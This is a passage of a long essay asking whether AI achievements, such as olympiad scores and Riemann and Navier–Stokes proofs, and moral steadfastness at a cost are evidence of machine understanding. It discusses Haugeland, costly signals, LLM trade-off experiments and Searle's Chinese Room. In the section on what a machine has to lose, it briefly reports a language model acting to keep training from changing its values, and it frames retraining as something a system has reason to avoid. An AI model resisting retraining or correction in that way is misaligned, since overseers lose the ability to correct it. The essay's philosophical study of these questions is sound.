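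He was wise to write "worthy of", because the Nobel Prizes in the sciences go only to people. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. AlphaFold received no share, but that is not evidence about what it understands, just as the court rulings on DABUS were not evidence about what DABUS understands.

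Better evidence about AlphaFold came from CASP, a competition in which research groups predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted many of them almost as accurately as experiments could. Because CASP used dozens of new cases, the result showed a general ability, though a narrow one. But DeepMind warned users that it had not validated the program for predicting the effects of mutations. A mutation changes one part of a protein, so predicting its effects is the sort of task that the working definition of understanding is about. Neither the Nobel nor the CASP result settles whether AlphaFold understands proteins.

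### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Other people have put money on prize-level work. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out a bet dated 30 December 2024. Gary Marcus is a scientist and a well-known sceptic about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

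| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn a new video game within hours |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a plain-language description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check |

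If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, somebody who cared only about the money would have to be more than 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. But both men promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner's reward is choosing the charities. Forecasters were less confident than Brundage, giving him a 17% chance in an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

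A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the result. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The suggested rough limit for each task is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The books, screenplays and discoveries must be produced with "little or no human involvement". They only have to be of prize calibre, so a rule excluding machines from the Pulitzer would not matter.

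Only six tasks are below the hardest level, so Brundage needs at least two of the four hardest. Three of those four involve prize-level work, so he needs at least one of those three even if machines manage every other task.

Machines have come closest on the proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of Claude agents took a little under two weeks to turn the proof of that theorem into Lean. The bet instead requires 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with no failures. The case for a Nobel-calibre discovery is harder to make. People steered the Riemann proof, and the computing for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result cost an estimated $10 million or more, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). That is at least ten times the bet's rough limit. As for the books, expert readers in Chakrabarty's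 study preferred machine prose, but the passages were at most 450 words long. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. The judges need not rule on anything until the deadline.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they made no claim about understanding. The easiest tasks may be the most useful for testing understanding. Someone who watches a new film without reading reviews, and can say what the characters want and how that changed, has followed how one event depends on another. An Oscar-calibre screenplay might come from a system that can do this, or from one that produced a thousand drafts for someone else to choose from.

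### The Clay Millennium Prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) requires more than a correct proof:

1. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute must publish a complete solution. The institute can relax this condition if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct.
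2. The solution must survive at least two years of rigorous examination after publication.
3. Mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute may judge this from papers, conferences and even other awards for the same solution.
4. If the institute decides that the solution merits detailed consideration, a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, must examine it.
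5. The institute then decides who, if anyone, should receive the prize, and considers whether the solution depended crucially on insights that somebody had published earlier.

Levent Alpöge's 17 million lines of code have passed the Lean check, but a code release does not count as journal publication. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day he announced it, the institute could not have awarded the prize before 20 November 2028. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) therefore lists the Riemann hypothesis as mathematically solved, while the institute lists it as "active". OpenAI has also announced a construction that would settle half of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven, but the prize requires a full solution.

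In December the Clay Mathematics Institute conceded that it wrote its rules when computer verification was far less developed. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) nevertheless stands by the rules' principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". This refers to understanding by human mathematicians. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that he still has "to do the work" of understanding the Riemann proof, in an Associated Press story carried by HeadTopics, *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. If mathematicians do that work and the institute awards the prize, the award will be good evidence that they understand the proof, but they could come to understand it whether or not Claude does.

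The rules on credit refer to awarding a prize to "one person" or to "multiple solvers" or their heirs, and do not mention machines. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do about the Riemann proof. OpenAI has said that it won't seek the Navier–Stokes prize. If the institute awarded that prize anyway, the recipients could include Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose published strategy OpenAI's agents followed.

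Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize because the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he had relied on. He had already declined the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Refusing these prizes did not change how well he understood his proof.

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, whom The Week also quotes, compares the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph of helicopter technology but not of mountaineering. Her comparison gives a reasonable ground for refusing a machine a mathematics prize, but it doesn't show that the machine understands nothing about the mathematics.

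### Mathematical olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, avoids some of these difficulties. Each contest has six new problems worth seven points each, and markers can score a machine's proofs without deciding who deserves credit. About 8% of contestants win gold medals, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The machines' results do not all have the same standing, because different people marked them.

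| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators, confirmed by the IMO's president |
| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | 35 | Former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
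| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude, in an investor's own test |

In 2025 the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's score and called its solutions "astonishing in many respects", IT-Online (2025) reports. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Hassabis as saying that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified the results. OpenAI announced its own score without going through this official grading, and VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* describes the backlash.

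Some of the people who marked the students' papers disliked the word "officially". One grader writes in *IMO 2025* (2025) that such claims are "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual graders is very different from using channels that the contest's officials endorse. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally work from confidential marking schemes and discuss the marks with each other and with the teams' leaders. The complaint about the label is fair, but it gives little reason to doubt the proofs. DeepMind published its solutions, so any competent mathematician can check them without relying on the markers.

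For 2026 the evidence of official marking is less direct. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the organisers, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that Huawei's solutions went through the same process, but that agents based on Claude marked those of the other four systems. Deedy Das, who ran that test, is a partner at Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The marking was therefore not independent, though his results may well be right.

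Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu also said the rules banned people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions. Such a ban rules out the kind of selection that Jason Allen did. The system may still have made many attempts and picked one itself, and the two companies have not said how many. Picking the right proof without help takes some ability to tell good proofs from bad, so this weakens the evidence of understanding less than human selection would. Companies can also tune a model to the contest by training it heavily on old olympiad problems, though students practise on them a great deal too.

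Only seven of the 666 students at the 2026 olympiad got a perfect score of 42. A student's medal is evidence of much more than the six proofs, because people who can write such proofs tend to have other mathematical abilities too. A medalist can almost certainly explain her proof to a classmate, say which step would fail if the question were slightly different, and learn a new branch of mathematics from a textbook. Perelman had a perfect score at the 1982 olympiad and later proved the Poincaré conjecture.

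A machine's score supports fewer of these inferences, for the same reason that a high mark in the bar exam showed less about GPT-4 than it would about a law student. The 2025 results were a good sign of future progress, since newer models were solving open research problems a year later. But the results were a poor guide to what else the same model could do. Examiners have to test a machine separately for abilities they would take for granted in a student with a medal, such as knowing that 9.9 is greater than 9.11.

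## Keeping to moral values at a cost

An olympiad medal shows that a system's proofs are correct, but not that the system cares whether they are. Some philosophers think nothing can understand a proof, or anything else, without caring about getting it right. This is one reason a sceptic might ask to see a machine keep to a moral value when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

Understanding a value and living up to it seem to be different things. A swindler may understand fairness very well, since he has to know what a fair price is in order to overcharge. A dog may stay loyal to its owner through hunger and cold without any idea of what loyalty is. Anyone who treats good conduct as a sign of understanding therefore needs an argument, and the best-known one comes from the philosopher John Haugeland.

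### Giving a damn

In a 1979 paper on language, Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He explained his later views in an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). Put in steps, with the link to understanding spelled out, the argument runs:

1. To understand something, one must have thoughts or make claims that are about it.
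2. A claim is about something only if it can be right or wrong, depending on how that thing actually is.
3. So whoever makes the claim must hold it to how things are, and treat a clash between the claim and the world as a problem to solve.
4. Only someone who cares about being right does this.
5. Computers don't care about anything.
6. So computers don't understand anything.

Haugeland could accept that a computer's output is about things in a borrowed sense. The numbers in LOOK-UP's table are about falling objects because people timed the falls and use the table that way. The argument concerns claims whose meaning doesn't come from somebody else.

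Haugeland's main example is science. Suppose a chemist weighs a sealed flask before and after a reaction and finds that it has become lighter. Someone who didn't care would write down both numbers and stop there. The chemist can't accept the result, because it contradicts her theory that mass doesn't vanish, so she checks the balance, looks for a leak and repeats the experiment. Haugeland calls this ordinary responsibility, and it usually succeeds.

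If flasks went on getting lighter in every laboratory for years, chemists would have to consider giving up the theory, and perhaps much of the way they do chemistry. Haugeland calls this deeper attitude existential commitment, which means holding oneself to the standards of a practice while being ready to give the practice up if the world keeps failing to fit it. He requires only that some people face such a crisis some of the time.

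Haugeland treats scientific honesty and moral conscience as parts of a single ability to take responsibility for what one values and does. People can distinguish what they ought to do from what they have been told to do, and they can refuse. A computer, he argues, cannot refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. He thinks it "absurd, and even vile" to say that a person who refuses out of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. A machine that stood by a value even when it lost something by doing so would be an apparent counterexample to step 5, so the sceptic's request makes sense.

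The point about programs is less convincing than the rest. In the same interview, Haugeland dismisses Searle's Chinese Room because nobody had suggested that the processor would understand Chinese. People hoped that the whole system would. The point about programs could be answered in a similar way. The chips that run a language model carry out every instruction, but the model can still decline a user's request, much as a person can refuse an order even though her nerve cells can't.

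The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith reached a similar view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is skill in calculation, which he thought AI systems already had in abundance. Judgment is fair and open-minded deliberation based on ethical commitment and care for the world. A navigation program can reckon the fastest route to a hospital. An ambulance driver with judgment abandons that route when she sees the road is flooded, because she cares about the patient.

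Smith held that a system must be able to tell appearance from reality and "must care about the difference", as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Mitchell agrees, and she counts gold medals in mathematics competitions and predictions of protein structure as reckoning rather than judgment. If she is right, a machine could win every prize in the previous section without judgment.

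One objection is that many people understand things they don't care about. An actuary may understand life insurance perfectly and be bored by it. Haugeland could reply that she doesn't have to love insurance, but she does have to care whether her figures are right, at least while she is working on them. A swindler, too, has to be right about what his victim believes.

This reply works, but it weakens the meaning of "caring". If caring only means noticing a mismatch and working to remove it, some software could care by testing its own predictions, tracing its errors and dropping a model that kept failing. If caring means more than that, such as feeling bothered, step 4 becomes hard to believe. A mathematician who felt nothing about her mistakes but always found and corrected them would seem to understand mathematics well enough.

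Bennett Helm, another philosopher, accepts that truth depends on commitment but thinks Haugeland was wrong to treat existential commitment as fundamentally an individual matter. He thinks people undertake it jointly and hold one another to it through emotions such as resentment, gratitude and trust. If the chemist hid the awkward reading, her colleagues would be indignant, and she would know they had a right to be.

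If Helm is right, no machine could show existential commitment in a test it takes alone. The machine would have to belong to a group whose members hold each other responsible. People already get angry with chatbots that invent facts, and the chatbots apologise. It is much less clear that a chatbot can hold anybody responsible in return.

Existential commitment involves letting go as well as holding firm. A good chemist, for example, doesn't insist forever that the balance must be faulty. A machine that kept to a rule whatever happened would satisfy a sceptic who only wanted to see firmness, but Haugeland would have reason to object.

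### Fair prices for the wrong reasons

In 1785, Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everybody the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He does this because it is good for business. His conduct is fair, but it gives no reason to think he would still deal fairly if cheating paid better.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, separates conforming to a norm from being committed to it. Applied to the shop, his first version of the distinction looks like this:

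| | Charges a fair price | Overcharges |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to fairness | Deserves praise | Deserves blame, at least on the face of it |
| Not committed to fairness | Merely conforms | Not competent enough to be accountable |

The last cell fits a faulty vending machine better than a swindler, because most people would readily blame a swindler. But the table is useful in showing that a person's commitment can show in how he responds to failure. A committed shopkeeper may overcharge someone by mistake, but when the customer complains, he accepts that he was wrong and tries to do better.

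Fleig-Goldstein wants to detect commitment in AI systems without having to find beliefs inside them, which he expects to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. He proposes changing a system's limits, such as its memory or energy, and checking whether it still pursues its goal as well as the new limits allow. He calls this ability meta-reflection. For example, a chess program that looks five moves ahead may use a rule of thumb that works well at that depth. If it is then made able to look fifty moves ahead but keeps to the old rule, it fails the test because it is no longer playing as well as it could.

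The test also gives a way to compare the strength of commitments. Let B(X) be the set of conditions under which X stops doing the best it can for the goal. Then X is more strongly committed than Y if

B(X) ⊊ B(Y)

which means that everything that defeats X also defeats Y, and something else defeats Y too. Suppose Ann, a vegan, eats meat only when she is starving, while Ben eats it when he is starving and also when refusing would offend his host. Ann is more committed than Ben. Cara eats meat to avoid offending her hosts but would rather starve than do so on a desert island. Nobody can rank Ann and Cara in this way, because neither set contains the other.

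Two people who both give in and eat meat on the island may still differ in their moral views. One thinks eating meat there is wrong, while the other thinks the rule against it has an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein suggests strengthening their resolve, perhaps with a drug that increases grit. The first person might then hold out, but the drug would make no difference to the second.

His claim that meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment is harder to accept. Kant's shopkeeper could pass many of these tests in a town where honesty is profitable. If he is tired or loses his calculator, he will find another way to charge the right price, because he still wants customers to come back. The test has to change his incentives as well as his abilities.

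Even a real commitment may have nothing to do with morality. Fleig-Goldstein allows that a system can be committed to any goal, including winning at chess. Imagine a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because his guild requires them, and who would ruin himself rather than break a guild rule. He is committed to obeying the guild rather than to fairness, so he would cheat if the guild ordered its members to.

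In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes acting in accordance with moral reasons from acting for them. A man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him lacks the right reason. Semler argues that the same is always true of a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers. It avoids sexist replies because raters marked them down, and it would have learned to produce them if the raters had liked them.

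Moral conduct comes closest to understanding when someone acts for the right reason. Someone who charges a price because it is fair must have some grasp of what makes it fair, and so of what would make it unfair. Unlike the loyal guild member, who would have to look up the rule, she could say how the price should change if the cloth had a hole in it, or what to do when a customer misreads the label and pays too much.

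A conversation about ethics may not reveal any of this. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral Turing test, in which the judge asks only about morality. Kant's shopkeeper and the swindler could both explain very well why nobody should overcharge a child. Allen and his colleagues also considered showing the judge descriptions of what the person and the machine had done. The judge could then catch the swindler, but not the shopkeeper, because the shopkeeper does nothing wrong.

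The answers may not even be consistent. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, according to the paper's abstract. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and more inclined to favour doing nothing in the moral dilemmas.

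In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the wording of a question could change which action the model favoured. For example, a model that answers "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" has advised silence and then advised against it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models also showed these biases in more naturalistic cases, while human participants did not.

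We wouldn't call a shopkeeper committed to fairness if his prices depended on how customers phrased the question. The result is therefore good evidence against commitment in the models that Cheung and colleagues tested, though newer models' answers may no longer depend on phrasing. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because a system can understand a dilemma fairly well and still be biased towards one word. Consistent answers wouldn't establish commitment, though, because a model gives up nothing when it recommends that somebody else make a sacrifice.

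### When a cost is informative

Economists and biologists use the idea of a costly signal for cases in which talk is cheap. A costly signal is an act that shows a trait because it costs a pretender more than it is worth to him. For it to work, the act must also be worthwhile for someone who really has the trait. If *V* is what the act is worth to an agent and *c* is what it costs, the condition is

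*V*(committed) − *c*(committed) > 0 > *V*(pretender) − *c*(pretender)

If a pretender and a committed agent face the same cost, it can tell them apart only if it is more than the act is worth to the pretender and less than it is worth to the committed agent. Suppose that treating a customer fairly is worth £20 in future business to Kant's shopkeeper, and £500 to his neighbour, who would hate to cheat anybody. The cost would then have to be between £20 and £500.

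| Gain from cheating | Kant's shopkeeper | His neighbour | What honesty shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | Honest | Honest | Nothing |
| £100 | Cheats | Honest | Commitment |
| £2,000 | Cheats | Cheats | Neither of them is honest |

Only a temptation between £20 and £500 distinguishes the two men. Both resist a small one, and even a committed person may give in to a very large one. An examiner who didn't know these figures could easily choose an amount that fails to distinguish them.

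An audience can spoil the test by rewarding the refusal. If a newspaper promises to write about honest shopkeepers, Kant's shopkeeper will gladly turn down £100, because the article is cheap advertising. Developers can create a similar problem without meaning to. If they have rewarded a model for stories and answers in which machines refuse bribes, refusing a bribe in a test may be what the training made easiest. This is an instance of gaming, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone or any other plan.

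### What a machine has to lose

The shopkeeper's test also depends on his wanting money. Nobody can assume that a language model has a similar want, so each of the usual candidates for a cost needs examining.

Points and coins are the easiest rewards to give and take away, but they may be only numbers in a prompt. Losing 20 points in a game isn't a sacrifice for a person who doesn't care about the score.

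Ending a conversation might be a loss for a model that was trying to help someone, or it might equally be a relief. According to Tagliabue and Dung (2025), *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for leaving abusive conversations and explained it as part of its research on model welfare. Either way, the same model is usually holding many other conversations at the time.

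An operator who shuts down a model normally keeps the file and can start it again unchanged a year later. If the system is pursuing a goal, being off for a year may well get in the way, so shutdown can be a loss in relation to that goal. This claim is more modest than the comparison people make with death, which makes shutdown sound like the greatest loss of all.

Retraining is different because it can change what the system pursues. A system that acts on certain values has a reason to avoid retraining that would replace them, even if it doesn't fear retraining, because its successor won't act on them. Researchers have observed a language model acting to keep training from changing its values, so retraining is perhaps the best candidate for something that functions as a cost.

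Mitchell would not count any of these as real costs, because she thinks that chatbots have no self that could have anything at stake. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, explain what having a stake might look like in a simple case. A bacterium constantly adjusts to its surroundings to keep itself alive, whereas current AI systems optimise for objectives that somebody else has set. The contrast is real, but a bacterium understands nothing even though its life is at stake, so having a stake is not enough for understanding. Anyone who thinks that a machine needs something at stake to understand therefore still needs Haugeland's argument.

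This kind of test risks being circular. Giving something up shows that a machine cares about a moral value only if we already know that it cares about what it gives up. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by first checking what the machine avoids losing in other settings. If it reliably avoids losing points across many ordinary tasks, then losing points counts as a sacrifice, whether or not the machine feels anything. Researchers can then measure how many points it will give up to stay honest. Scientists who study animals use a similar method when they measure how much cold an animal will tolerate to reach better food.

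### Experiments with pain and coins

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted the animal method to nine language models. They asked each model to choose 1, 2 or 3, and told it that it would score that many points and should aim for as many as possible. They also told it that choosing 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain. They varied the stated strength of the pain from 1 to 10 in one set of prompts and from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" in another, and ran each version 50 times. When the prompt mentioned no pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time.

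On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the three points when the pain was slight and mostly gave them up once it passed a threshold. To find the threshold, Keeling and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability *p* of choosing 3 at pain level *x*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*x*))

The model switches where *p* falls to one half, at *x* = −β₀/β₁. With made-up values of β₀ = 4 and β₁ = −0.8, the switch comes at level 5, and the probability of choosing 3 is about 0.96 at level 1 and 0.08 at level 8. For GPT-4o, each extra level of pain divided the odds of choosing 3 by about five.

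Four of the nine models made at least one such trade-off, counting a second experiment in which choosing 2 brought pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was, which the researchers attributed to safety training or similar controls. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain, but seldom refused when the pain was "excruciating". Command R+ went back to collecting points when the pain was excruciating. Both models seem to have misread how the words for pain were ranked.

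The pain in this experiment existed only in the text of the prompt. Keeling and colleagues do not claim that any model is sentient, and they point out that a model could represent how pain motivates people without being motivated by it. In that case the experiment gives little evidence about whether the model sacrificed anything, but it is still modest evidence of understanding. A model that gives up points only when the pain is bad enough is tracking how a sensible choice depends on the amount of pain, which it could also do for a character in a novel.

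Before introducing a cost, Tagliabue and Dung tried to find out what models prefer. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, using three versions of the question and 100 calls for each. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 frequently mentioned consciousness. Each model then explored four virtual rooms with 20 letters in each. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

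When the models could roam freely, Sonnet 4 read an average of 9.8 letters on its favourite topics and 2.3 critical letters, while Opus 4 read 4.6 and 2.0. Sonnet 3.7 had almost no preference. In other sessions, the researchers introduced coins after the model had read four letters. In the cost condition, the model received 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter the favourite room but only 2 to enter the critical one. In the reward condition, it earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the critical one. Each model had ten sessions in each condition, making 90 in all. The table gives the average number of letters read.

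| Model | Cost: favourite topics | Cost: criticism | Reward: favourite topics | Reward: criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 kept to its favourite topics in both conditions, but only narrowly when the critical room paid better. The two Sonnet models read slightly more letters on their favourite topics than critical ones in the cost condition, but switched to the critical room when it paid better. Sonnet 3.7 averaged 1,150 coins in ten minutes, largely by walking in and out of the critical room.

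It is hard to say what the models gave up in any of this. They could use the coins only to enter rooms, and Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never gave the models a reason to save or spend them. Once a model had paid to enter a room, it could read as much as it liked there. A model that understood the rules could have paid 20 coins, read all 20 of its favourite letters and kept its other 180 coins. Sonnet 4 failed to grasp this, and Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left.

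One session did look like a model giving up coins for a principle. Opus 4 wrote that it had to "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins" and stopped going into rooms to collect them. But in the next session, the same model went in and out of the critical room to pile up coins, and described this as a deeply moving form of service. Since it used moral language both when it held back and when it collected coins, that language is poor evidence of commitment in either session.

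In a separate experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave these models and one open-source model a questionnaire of 42 statements about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. The models' ratings generally shifted when the researchers changed the task in ways that should not have mattered, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word. The shifts were not simply random, but a person's sense of purpose would not normally depend on such changes.

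Neither team set out to test moral commitment, and neither set a moral value against a loss that the model had already been shown to avoid. A researcher could run such a test by combining their methods. She might first confirm that a model works hard for a bonus across many tasks. She could then ask it to sell a used car with bad brakes and offer the bonus only if the buyer doesn't find out about them. By raising the bonus, she could find the point at which the model stops telling the truth, as Keeling and colleagues did with pain. If the model told the truth however large the bonus, she would still have to find out why.

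### Values that somebody trained in

One possible explanation is that the developers trained the model to tell the truth. Tagliabue and Dung make a related point about feelings. If a developer trains a model to deny having feelings, or to say that it suffers, the model's statements are no evidence that what it says is true. Likewise, if a developer rewards a model for standing firm, its firmness may show only that the training worked.

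Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppression, since others imposed values on both. They draw on theories of autonomy that require a person to have values of her own and to be able to reflect on them critically. Endorsing one's values isn't always enough, because someone may sincerely approve of her own subordination after a lifetime of being taught to. By this standard, a chatbot's endorsement of honesty doesn't settle whether the value is its own.

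But people don't choose their first values either. Parents scold children for lying and praise them for sharing, and a child who grew up with other parents might have learned to admire a clever lie. If training were enough to disqualify a value, hardly anybody would have moral commitments. Turing gave a similar answer about originality when he said nobody can be sure their own work didn't grow from a seed a teacher planted.

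Semler accepts that children learn partly from rewards, but says that as they grow up, they become able to reflect on moral principles and reason about them. She doubts that training on patterns and human ratings can give a machine the same ability. This is a better objection than simply saying that the machine was trained, because it concerns what the system can do now. Evidence can also count for or against it, and a doubt based on the chatbots of early 2025 may not hold for later systems.

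A person shows this ability when she departs from what she was taught for a reason her teachers would recognise. Someone whose parents praised her for honesty may lie to a violent man about where his wife is hiding, and explain that people value honesty because others need to trust them, which doesn't require her to help him find his wife. She has understood something about honesty that a child who never lies may not have. A machine that departed from its training for a similar reason would provide similar evidence, but its developers might well record this as a fault and train the machine not to do it again.

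## The objection that achievements prove too little

Every achievement so far has had a rival explanation that doesn't involve understanding. Emmy's mazurkas came from fragments of Chopin, NASA's antenna came from a blind search, and a model may refuse a bribe because its developers rewarded refusals. Some critics go further and reject achievements of any kind as evidence of understanding.

The strong version of this objection is that no performance, however good, could be evidence that a machine understands. Philosophers have argued for it with thought experiments. The modest version is that performance is poor evidence of understanding in the machines people actually build. This version depends on how engineers train those machines and how the machines fail.

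### Searle's Chinese Room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that answered questions about stories, such as what happened in a restaurant, and claimed that it understood them. The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 by imagining himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in symbols which, unknown to him, are questions. He follows the rules and passes back other symbols, which are good answers. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers.

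The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his case against "Strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really does understand:

1. If Strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So Strong AI is false.

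Searle's argument rests on a more general claim that programs work only on the shapes of symbols (syntax) and that shapes alone are never enough for meaning (semantics). He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, but he denied that running a program is enough for thinking.

If his argument is sound, no achievement can be evidence that a computer understands merely by running its program, even though the argument itself isn't about evidence. The odds of such understanding would be zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not raise them.

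The most common reply, which Haugeland shared, is that Searle is only doing the job of a computer's processor. The whole system, including the rule book and his notes, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

David Cole and Ned Block doubt that Searle would be the whole system, and think the case would be more like two people in one head. Suppose someone asks the program Searle has memorised, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers won't give Searle's height or breakfast, and his own beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. If anyone understands these questions, it isn't Searle, so he can't settle whether anyone does by reporting that he doesn't. This doesn't show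 that anyone else understands them, but it does mean that the conclusion doesn't follow from the second premise.

Another reply is that the room lacks understanding because it is isolated from the world. People know what a hamburger is because they have seen and eaten them, so a computer in a robot's body, with cameras and arms, might connect its symbols to things. Searle answered that a camera would only supply more symbols. If its pictures reached him as digits on a ticker tape, he would have more work to do but would understand hamburgers no better. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this showed only that a man with a rule book is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, and that some other link might be the right kind.

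Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that language models have refuted Searle, because they do connect words to meanings. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings usually get similar lists. In a simplified version with two numbers, for deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake might be (8, 3), a scorpion (5, 2) and a tiger (10, 10), which puts the rattlesnake much closer to the scorpion than to the tiger. Some models can also recognise an apple through a phone's camera.

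Searle's argument is weakened but not refuted. He could do a language model's arithmetic on paper without learning any Chinese, so his second premise still holds. But it becomes more plausible that something else in the room has some understanding, because notes that record how danger and speed vary from one animal to another meet part of the working definition of understanding. Searle wanted more than this, and his later summaries of the argument tie understanding to consciousness.

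Turing anticipated the remaining reply when he wrote of the polite convention that everyone thinks. We judge that other people understand Chinese by how they behave, so to be consistent, it seems we must judge the same of a computer that behaves equally well. Searle answered that the issue was what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that it can't just be computation and its output, because those can exist without understanding.

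This objection works against someone who defines understanding as performance, but not against someone who only treats performance as evidence of understanding. Searle's critics add that if real understanding made no difference to what anyone did, natural selection could not have favoured it.

A better defense of Searle is that other people have brains like ours and learned their language much as we did, so the same answers may be stronger evidence of understanding in a person than in a computer. But this defense amounts to the modest version of the objection.

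### Block's look-up machine

One difficulty with the Chinese Room is that Searle never says what is in the rule book. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine whose contents are perfectly clear. He considers a Turing test that lasts an hour:

1. Only a finite number of sequences of sentences can be typed in an hour.
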